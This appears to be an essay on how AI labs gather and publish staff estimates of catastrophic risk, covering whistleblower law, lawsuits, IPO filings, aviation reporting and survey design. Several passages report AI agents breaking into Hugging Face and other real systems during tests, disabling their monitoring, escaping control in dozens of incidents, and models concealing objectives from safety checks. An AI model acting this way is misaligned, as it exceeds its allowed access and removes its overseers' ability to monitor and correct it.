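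The United States has no federal law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the company has broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve such proposals in August 2026. A month later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to legislate before the November elections had essentially gone. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

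### Exit agreements and shares

Until 2024, staff leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo was one of those who refused. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law offered him little protection, and that the company backed down because of press coverage.

In May 2024 OpenAI told former staff that it wouldn't cancel their vested shares. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and released former staff from existing non-disparagement agreements, except those that bound both sides. It has since set up a hotline for anonymous reports. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised not to use them in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

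Staff at both companies must still protect confidential information. A former researcher may therefore be free to say that a risk is 10% but not to describe the test that convinced them, which leaves the public unable to judge the estimate.

Shares can also discourage candour even when the contract has no clause about criticism. Suppose a researcher's contract gives them $4 million of shares in four equal yearly portions. If they are dismissed or resign in protest after a year, they lose $3 million. Coxon resigned in protest before his first Anthropic shares vested. A company could reduce this pressure by letting people who leave over a documented safety concern keep the next year's portion. It would need an outside panel to decide who qualifies, because otherwise anyone about to leave would have a financial reason to claim a safety concern.

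### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had strict controls. The state is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and no court has ruled on its allegations.

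In its lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, California uses several of OpenAI's own warnings against the company. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable partly because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also quotes current and former employees who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and cites OpenAI's disclosure that internal agents could disable their monitoring and the company's research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

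A lawyer reading this might advise a company to write down less, but California also objects to OpenAI withholding information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, and had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that every major lab has identified the same problem, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack.

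Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI also suggests that a written warning is most damaging to a company that did nothing about it. The state's Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users, and the accusations included suppressing and ignoring internal safety warnings.

Asking staff for candid risk estimates can raise or lower a company's expected loss, depending on whether it acts on them. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance of an incident that would cost it $500 million, or $700 million if the victims can prove that its staff foresaw the danger. If the company never asks its staff, its expected loss is $50 million. If it asks them and ignores the answer, the expected loss rises to $70 million. If it asks them and makes repairs that halve the chance of an incident, the expected loss falls to $35 million, so asking is worthwhile as long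 as the repairs cost less than $15 million.

Individual staff have different incentives, because they don't pay the damages or save the $15 million. They may want to avoid having to explain a blunt message to a hostile lawyer three years later. A bare "30%, this is crazy" is also easy to misuse. An estimate is fairer to everyone if the record includes the exact question, the date, the evidence the person had seen and what the company did next.

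Some companies may try to keep estimates out of court by having lawyers run the survey. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court confirmed that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell a company's lawyers, but not the underlying facts. A survey run mainly to decide whether to release a model probably wouldn't qualify, and a company that publishes a rating based on the answers would find it harder to keep them secret.

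### What companies tell investors

US securities law lets investors sue over a misleading registration statement, the document in which a company describes itself before selling shares, without proving intent to deceive. This gives the company a strong reason to mention every serious danger. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors among the 335 in Anthropic's October filing. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had 38 in a filing of more than 250. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put Anthropic's risk section at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public.

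Lawyers add risk factors to prevent lawsuits, so the length of Anthropic's IPO filing doesn't measure how worried anyone is. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers what could go wrong for shareholders and has little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The filing is a draft, and Anthropic can still change it.

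The filing and Anthropic's safety documents discuss some of the same risks, including the risk that misaligned models could damage the company from inside. According to Nolan, the filing warns investors that misbehaviour by internally used models could "introduce vulnerabilities into our systems or into the training of future models". The August risk report also considered hidden weaknesses in code, and rated the overall risk from misalignment "low". The two documents are consistent, because something with a 2% chance of happening "could" happen. But an investor who reads only the filing can't tell whether the chance is 2% or 40%.

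The filing and the August report are harder to reconcile on whether Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. According to Nolan, Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". The August report relied heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to be good at hiding misbehaviour. Both statements could be true if the models had improved but were still fairly bad at hiding it, but readers need both documents to judge how likely Anthropic is to notice.

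Both also describe the incidents in which four Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that the filing told investors Anthropic had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. Anthropic's September assessment of the incidents likewise found no concealment. But investors would also want to know that it judged the behaviour misaligned, on the grounds that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that the systems were real.

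In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in such a filing isn't false merely because it proves wrong. It can be false if the company doesn't believe it, and it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it reached the opinion. The Court added that a company needn't mention one junior lawyer's doubts if six senior colleagues had approved. By analogy, a lab could probably call a risk "low" without telling investors that one of 11 researchers had said 30%, but leaving that out would be much riskier legally if eight of them had said it.

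A share sale may also give staff new protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is securities fraud. A researcher who thinks a listed lab has misled investors about catastrophic risk could have a federal claim if the lab retaliated, even though Congress has passed no law about AI whistleblowers. An honest disagreement about whether the risk is 1% or 5% wouldn't support such a claim.

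### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same ground after misunderstanding a similar instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots didn't know about the near miss.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by asking pilots to report mistakes and near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power over them, to receive the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976.

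Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip, and analysts can call them with questions. NASA then returns the strip, stamped with the date as proof of filing, and removes identifying details before adding the report to a public database. Federal rules bar the FAA from using the reports to punish anyone.

If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still investigate and record it. But it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person filed a report within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of the violation. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the person had no FAA violation in the previous five years, and the case doesn't show a lack of competence. The system doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with names attached.

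NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports, with roughly 100,000 a year recently. NASA says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. The system has issued thousands of alerts about hazards such as confusing charts and faulty equipment. This record is good evidence that people will report their own mistakes when the rules are clear and the recipient can't punish them. It is harder to show how many lives the system has saved, because radar, training and cockpit warning systems improved over the same decades.

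Reports also do little good if nobody acts on them. Pilots had used the system to report close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan National Airport before an airliner and an army helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. Investigators later found that planes and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times since October 2021.

### Would this work for probability estimates?

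A similar system would suit incidents at AI labs. A researcher whose careless settings let a model reach the internet could report it within ten days to an outside body, which would warn other labs without naming anyone. Such warnings would be useful because one lab may already have had the near miss that another is about to repeat, as happened with United and TWA.

Probability estimates fit the aviation reporting system less well. Analysts can check a pilot's report of an event against other evidence, and the report stays useful without a name. An anonymous "10%" is of little use unless the reader knows the question and the reasons. Thinking a risk is high also isn't an offence, so a regulator has no violation to forgive. The researcher needs protection from an employer, which the aviation system was not designed to provide.

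Voluntary reports would also distort the average. Suppose a lab has 1,000 staff, of whom 100 put a risk at 20% and 900 put it at 2%, for an average of 3.8%. If a fifth of the more worried group file a report but only one in 50 of the others do, the outside body receives 38 estimates that average about 11.5%. NASA similarly warns that its reports can't show how often something happens. An outside body that wants estimates should therefore ask everyone, or a random sample, and use voluntary reports to learn about the incidents that led to the estimates.

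Legislators could go further and keep estimates out of court altogether. Supporters could argue that staff will write honestly only if no plaintiff can ever read their answers. But the public may need to know what the estimates said. If a model causes a disaster, a court may have to decide whether the company foresaw it, and its safety staff's written estimates could be the best evidence. A company could also hide embarrassing material by sending it through the protected channel.

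Aviation partly avoids this problem by protecting only the report. The FAA still has access to radar data, air traffic control recordings and maintenance records. A law for labs could likewise stop employers and courts from using an estimate against the person who gave it, and keep that person's name secret. Regulators and courts would still have access to the exact question, the full spread of answers, the test results and the company's decision. Staff would then have less reason to distort their answers, and the company couldn't use their protection to shield itself.

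SB 53 already keeps a good deal of information from the public. It exempts employees' reports from the state's public records law, along with the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of the employee reports, without names. Developers may also redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify each redaction and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could still find what was removed.

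## Testing one design against another and choosing

No lab appears to have published a test of whether its staff give lower risk estimates when a manager will read them. A company with a few hundred staff could run one in a morning by asking everyone the same questions and choosing at random who will see each person's answers.

### A randomised comparison

Suppose a lab wants to know whether signing an answer changes it. An outside statistician groups 200 staff by team and seniority, then randomly assigns half of each group to sign their answers and the other half to answer anonymously. Everyone gets the same briefing and the same questions at the same time. The invitations differ only in the paragraph about who can link an answer to a person. Before anyone replies, the lab commits to comparing the share of signed and anonymous participants who put a particular risk above 10%.

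The lab can test the effect of who reads the answers in the same way, by telling half the staff that their manager will read them and the other half that an outside reader will. Timing is harder to test, because if one group answers a week before the release decision and the other a week after it, the second group may have seen new test results as well as the decision. The lab could make the comparison fairer by collecting one group's answers on the morning of the announcement and the other's that afternoon.

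The lab could vary all three things at once, with 25 people in each of the eight combinations. The test of each one would still use all 200 people. For example, 100 would sign and 100 wouldn't. Testing whether signing matters more when the reader is a manager would take about four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size.

Afterwards, the lab should ask all participants who they think could trace their answers. In a field experiment with 815 employees, one group got personal invitations and passwords for an online survey, while the other got a general invitation and needed no password. The two groups gave similar answers, which suggests that passwords don't matter much. But they also felt about equally anonymous, so the experiment can't show whether feeling anonymous affects people's answers.

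### How many people the test needs

Suppose 30% of the anonymous group and 18% of the named group put the risk above 10%. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.30 × 0.70/100 + 0.18 × 0.82/100) ≈ 0.060

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 12-point difference, so it runs from about 0 to 24 points. The table shows how the interval changes with group size. The last column gives the chance that the interval would exclude zero if the true effect were 12 points.

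| People in each group | Margin either side | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 39 points | 9% |
| 50 | 17 points | 29% |
| 100 | 12 points | 52% |
| 200 | 8 points | 81% |
| 550 | 5 points | Over 99% |

With nine people per group, about as many as Anthropic's survey on Mythos Preview would have allowed, the interval would run from −27 to 51 points. The formula is crude for such small groups, but a better one would also give a very wide range. If a lab found a clear effect with groups this small, its estimate would probably be too large, because the interval would exclude zero only if the measured difference were about 39 points or more.

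Asking for exact percentages reduces the number of people the test needs. If the logarithms of people's estimates follow a bell curve, about 100 people per group would be enough instead of 200.

The lab could also ask the same people twice, once under each condition. If each person's two answers are strongly correlated (0.7), about 31 people in total would be enough. But people may repeat their first answer to look consistent, and somebody has to link the two answers, so the second answer can be confidential but not anonymous. Several labs could instead run the same test and pool the results. For example, four labs with 50 people per group would have 200 per group.

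### Which group is closer to its beliefs

The 12-point difference doesn't show which group was honest, since the true share could be 30%, 18% or something in between.

Effort checks can show whether the anonymous group was merely careless. The lab could ask each person to name one test from the briefing, and check that nobody gives an incident a higher chance of happening within three months than within a year. If the true share is 18%, about 37% of the anonymous staff would have to tick yes or no at random to raise the reported share to 30%. If only 5% fail the checks, random answers probably account for less than two points of that 12-point increase.

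A group's estimates should also stay fairly stable when nothing has changed and move when there is important news. If the anonymous share rises from 30% to 45% after a model disables its monitoring in a test, while the named share stays at 18%, the named staff are probably holding back. But an anonymous share that jumps between 10% and 50% in months without news isn't a good guide to what staff believe.

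Later outcomes can show which group's answers are more useful, at least for events in the near future. Suppose staff in both groups predict which of 40 safety tests will reveal a serious problem, and ten of the tests do. The named group flags four of those ten and three of the other 30. The anonymous group flags seven of the ten and nine of the other 30.

The anonymous group has caught more problems, but it is no better at telling dangerous cases from harmless ones. Tetlock and Mellers describe forecasters like these, who separate signals from noise equally well but need different amounts of evidence before they raise an alarm. A lab may still prefer the anonymous group's answers, because missing a danger usually does more harm than investigating a false alarm.

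### Experiments with employees and experts

The closest evidence on whether it matters who runs a survey comes from a study of police officers. Marshall, Milligan-Saville and colleagues (2021), in *Mental health screening amongst police officers*, compared what 90 Australian officers told their employer with what they told university researchers. The officers first filled in the employer's questionnaire, knowing that a police psychologist might contact them. Within six weeks they answered the same questions for the researchers, who promised not to pass on anything that identified them. The officers reported 76% as many symptoms to their employer as to the researchers. The figure was 65% for constables and senior constables, and 82% for inspectors and superintendents.

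Officers with the most severe symptoms declared 70% to their employer, while those with the mildest declared 84%. If staff at a lab behave similarly, the company can't correct their estimates by scaling them all up by the same factor. Dividing every officer's figure by 0.76 would leave the figures for the most severe cases about 8% too low and those for the mildest about 10% too high.

This wasn't a randomised experiment, and all the officers answered their employer first, which may have made them notice more symptoms by the second survey. The employer and the university also made different promises, so the gap could come from those promises or from who was asking. Only 90 of the 694 officers invited completed both surveys. Chance may also explain some of the link with severity, because anyone who happened to score unusually high on the second survey would seem to have hidden more on the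 first.

Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012) varied only anonymity in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* They gave questionnaires to 611 British military personnel in Iraq, and alternate forms asked for a name and service number. They promised everyone that commanders wouldn't see individual answers. Even so, 4.8% of the anonymous group had probable post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1.7% of the named group. The difference for more common disorders was smaller and could have been due to chance.

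Only one person declined to take part, so missing answers can't explain the result, but it rests on a comparison of 15 cases against five. The result suggests that some people hold back even when researchers promise confidentiality. Fear and colleagues thought exaggeration on the anonymous forms was less likely, because nobody stood to gain from it. But some lab staff may want to force caution, which could give them a reason to exaggerate.

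In a much larger experiment, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023, *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*) interviewed 2,245 workers at two Bangladeshi clothing factories by phone about harassment by their supervisors. For some of the workers, a computer recorded "yes" for about two in every ten whatever they said, so nobody could be sure that a recorded yes was genuine. After the researchers corrected for the automatic answers, reports of sexual harassment were almost five percentage points higher than the 1.8% in the ordinary survey. Neither leaving out questions about a worker's team and supervisor nor having a friendly conversation beforehand had a clear effect on its own.

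Using a computer avoids the problem of people ignoring researchers' instructions to toss a coin, but staff have to trust whoever runs it. The method also works in smaller groups if the organiser fixes the number of automatic "yes" answers. In a team of 20 with four worried people and four automatic answers, the typical error is about five percentage points, compared with 21 for coins. But a leak would do more damage, because anyone who knows that four "yes" answers are automatic can tell from a total of five that at least one person really said yes.

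Journal reviewers are a better comparison for specialists, since they judge other experts' work. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* reports a 1999 trial at the medical journal BMJ. Asking reviewers to let authors know their names made no important difference to the quality of their reviews or to their recommendations, but it made them more likely to decline to review. In a later trial, the BMJ told reviewers that their signed reviews might appear online. According to EASE's *Open peer review* (2011), this had no important effect on quality either, but may have made reviews take longer and reduced the number of willing reviewers.

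In a trial at a psychiatry journal, reviewers who signed their reviews recommended rejecting 18% of papers, compared with 33% for those who didn't. They also spent about 24 minutes longer on each review, and their reviews were slightly better. Signing may therefore make an expert both more careful and more lenient. A lab that measured only the quality of the written reasons would miss the leniency.

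### Talk between groups, missing answers and consent

Colleagues will compare invitations, and this may change their answers. If a quarter of each group ends up answering as the other group would, a true 12-point effect shrinks to six points, and the lab needs about 800 people per group instead of 200. The lab can limit this by assigning whole teams to one condition, but teammates tend to think alike, so each extra person adds less information. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' answers, it needs almost twice the original 200 per group. An easier option is to have everyone answer within the same hour, which leaves less time to compare invitations.

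Missing answers can make the named and anonymous groups' results differ even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 25 are worried. In the named group, 60% of both the worried and the unworried reply, so 25% of replies express worry, which matches the true share. In the anonymous group, 80% of the worried reply but only 55% of the unworried do, so 33% of replies express worry.

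*Impact of different privacy conditions and incentives on survey response rate* (Murdoch, Simon and colleagues, 2014) reports on questionnaires mailed to 324 American veterans who had claimed disability benefits for PTSD. The researchers put an identifying number on the questionnaire, on the return envelope, or only on a separate postcard. The share of respondents reporting sexual abuse ranged from 14% to 33% and was highest in the envelope group, which had the middle level of privacy. Response rates ranged from 56% to 63% across the groups. Murdoch and colleagues concluded that such differences may have less to do with honesty than with who decides to answer.

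They also found a way to compare people who replied with people who didn't, even in the anonymous group. Each questionnaire had a code, disguised as part of the return address, that recorded broad characteristics such as age group and branch of service. The same code could have fitted thousands of veterans. A lab could use similar codes for large groups of staff, but it should tell them about the codes, because hiding them would undermine the promise of anonymity that the lab wants to test.

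A higher response rate also helps. Among the veterans, 68% of those who received $20 replied, compared with 53% of those who received $10. The lab should tell people which version they have only after they agree to take part. Boudreau and colleagues did this, and the response rates for their versions were very similar.

Staff can't refuse their employer as freely as they could refuse a stranger, so the lab should get approval from an outside ethics board. It should also publish its plan before collecting any answers. Managers shouldn't know who declined. Staff should know that the versions differ, even if this weakens the effect a little, and every promise of anonymity has to be true. Nobody should get less protection than in the company's usual survey. If that survey is already anonymous, the lab should ask for volunteers willing to sign their answers and randomise only among them. Anyone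 who knows of an urgent danger needs a separate way to report it.

Tetlock and Mellers recommend introducing accountability systems through phased trials, because a reform may do harm as easily as good. A lab could first try the system on 40 people to find confusing wording, then run the full test. They also warn that staff may take a new system as a sign of distrust, so the lab should explain that it wants to find out what works best.

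### Five designs compared

These judgments are rough, and they combine evidence from other settings with some guesswork. The costs are estimates for 60 respondents.

| | Named internal survey | Anonymous internal survey | Outside-run confidential panel | Scored tournament | Interviews by an external reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | Low if the answer is unwelcome | High if staff trust it | Fairly high | High for near events, low for catastrophe | Fairly high |
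| Effort | Fairly high | Often low | Fairly high | High | High |
| Use of expertise | Good | Poor | Good | Good, through track records | Very good |
| Follow-up | Easy | None | Through the outsider | Easy | Immediate |
| Use with 20 people | Good | Totals only | Good | Scores take years to mean much | Very good |
| Resistance to company editing | Low | Low | High if the outsider can publish | Medium | High if the reviewer can publish |
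| Cost | 30 staff hours | 30 staff hours | 45 staff hours and 80 for the outsider | 480 staff hours a year | 60 staff hours and 180 for the reviewer |

A company can edit an anonymous internal survey at least as easily as a named one, because it owns the answers and chooses which to publish. Omissions may even be harder to detect in an anonymous survey, because nobody outside the company can ask the respondents what they said.

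A tournament is partly protected against editing because outsiders can check many of the results. But Tetlock and Mellers point out that managers could raise their scores by adding easy questions or by counting errors as "almost right". Contestants may also hoard information or sabotage each other, which would be a serious drawback in a safety team even if forecasts improved.

Interviews get the most from experts, but face-to-face answers may be less candid than written ones, and the interviewer's manner could influence them. The factory experiment gives little reason to expect friendly conversation to solve this. Using a fixed script and collecting a written estimate before the interview is more reliable.

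### A specialist team of 20

For 20 specialists, the best combination is probably a confidential written estimate followed by a structured interview, both run by an external reviewer. Each specialist sends the reviewer a probability and a paragraph of reasons. The reviewer then interviews all 20 with the same script, lets them revise their estimates in private, and publishes the original and revised figures without names. This takes about 25 hours of staff time and 60 hours of the reviewer's time.

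In such a small team, the reasons behind people's estimates matter more than the average. If 19 people say 1% and one says 30%, the company needs to find out what that person has seen, which rules out a survey whose answers can't be traced to individuals.

The team shouldn't split into two groups to test the effect of anonymity, because with only ten people in each, the margin of error would be 37 percentage points. Instead, members can be asked once a year whether their last estimates matched their beliefs, in a survey whose answers can't be linked to them.

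This design would most likely fail because the specialists know each other's arguments. They could recognize who gave a published reason even after the reviewer had paraphrased it, and everyone would then be more careful in the next round. The reviewer should therefore publish only reasons that at least three people gave or that the author has agreed to share. The board can see the rest in private if the authors consent.

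### A company of 2,000

A larger company has the resources to use different methods for different questions. It could combine a confidential survey of a random sample, interviews with about 25 specialists, and a quarterly tournament on nearer-term events.

An outside organisation should run the survey twice a year and randomly assign half the sample to give confidential answers, which the organisation can follow up, and the other half to give unlinkable ones. If 63% reply, as in the factory experiment, the company has to invite about 640 people to get 200 replies from each half. At 30 minutes each, the replies would take about 200 hours of staff time. If the unlinkable answers are clearly higher and the effort checks are satisfactory, the company should publish both figures and treat the confidential one as probably too low.

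The survey would measure how widespread a worry is, the interviews would show why people have it, and the tournament would test the parts of it that can be checked against later events.

The greatest danger of this combination is that a precise average hides what the specialists know. Suppose 375 of the 400 respondents know little about the risk and say 1%, while the 25 who have studied it say 20%. The overall average is about 2.2%. The company should report the specialists' answers separately, and decide who counts as a specialist before it sees anyone's estimate.

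### A checklist for readers of the published report

Most people will see only what a company chooses to publish. They can still check the following:

1. **The question.** Does the report give the exact wording and the possible answers? "Unlikely" could mean 0.1% or 49%.
2. **The numbers.** How many people did the company invite, how many answered, and how did it count the rest? If everyone said no, divide three by the number of answers for a rough upper limit on the share who might have said yes.
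3. **The respondents.** Who chose them, and how much had they used the model?
4. **The audience.** Could anyone with influence over a person's pay or promotion see that person's answer?
5. **The timing.** Did staff answer before the company set a release date?
6. **The changes.** Did anyone revise an answer after a follow-up, and did the company also question people who gave reassuring answers?
7. **The rating.** How did the company turn the answers into a word such as "low", and did anyone disagree?
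8. **The outsider.** Did somebody independent see the original answers, with the right to publish a conclusion the company disliked?
9. **The other evidence.** Would the conclusion stand without the staff's judgment? After reviewing the Opus 4.6 survey, METR recommended that Anthropic also report other indicators that could give earlier warning.

If a report doesn't answer the first two questions, readers should give its staff survey almost no weight. A missing answer to one of the others is a reason for caution, though not evidence that anyone was dishonest.
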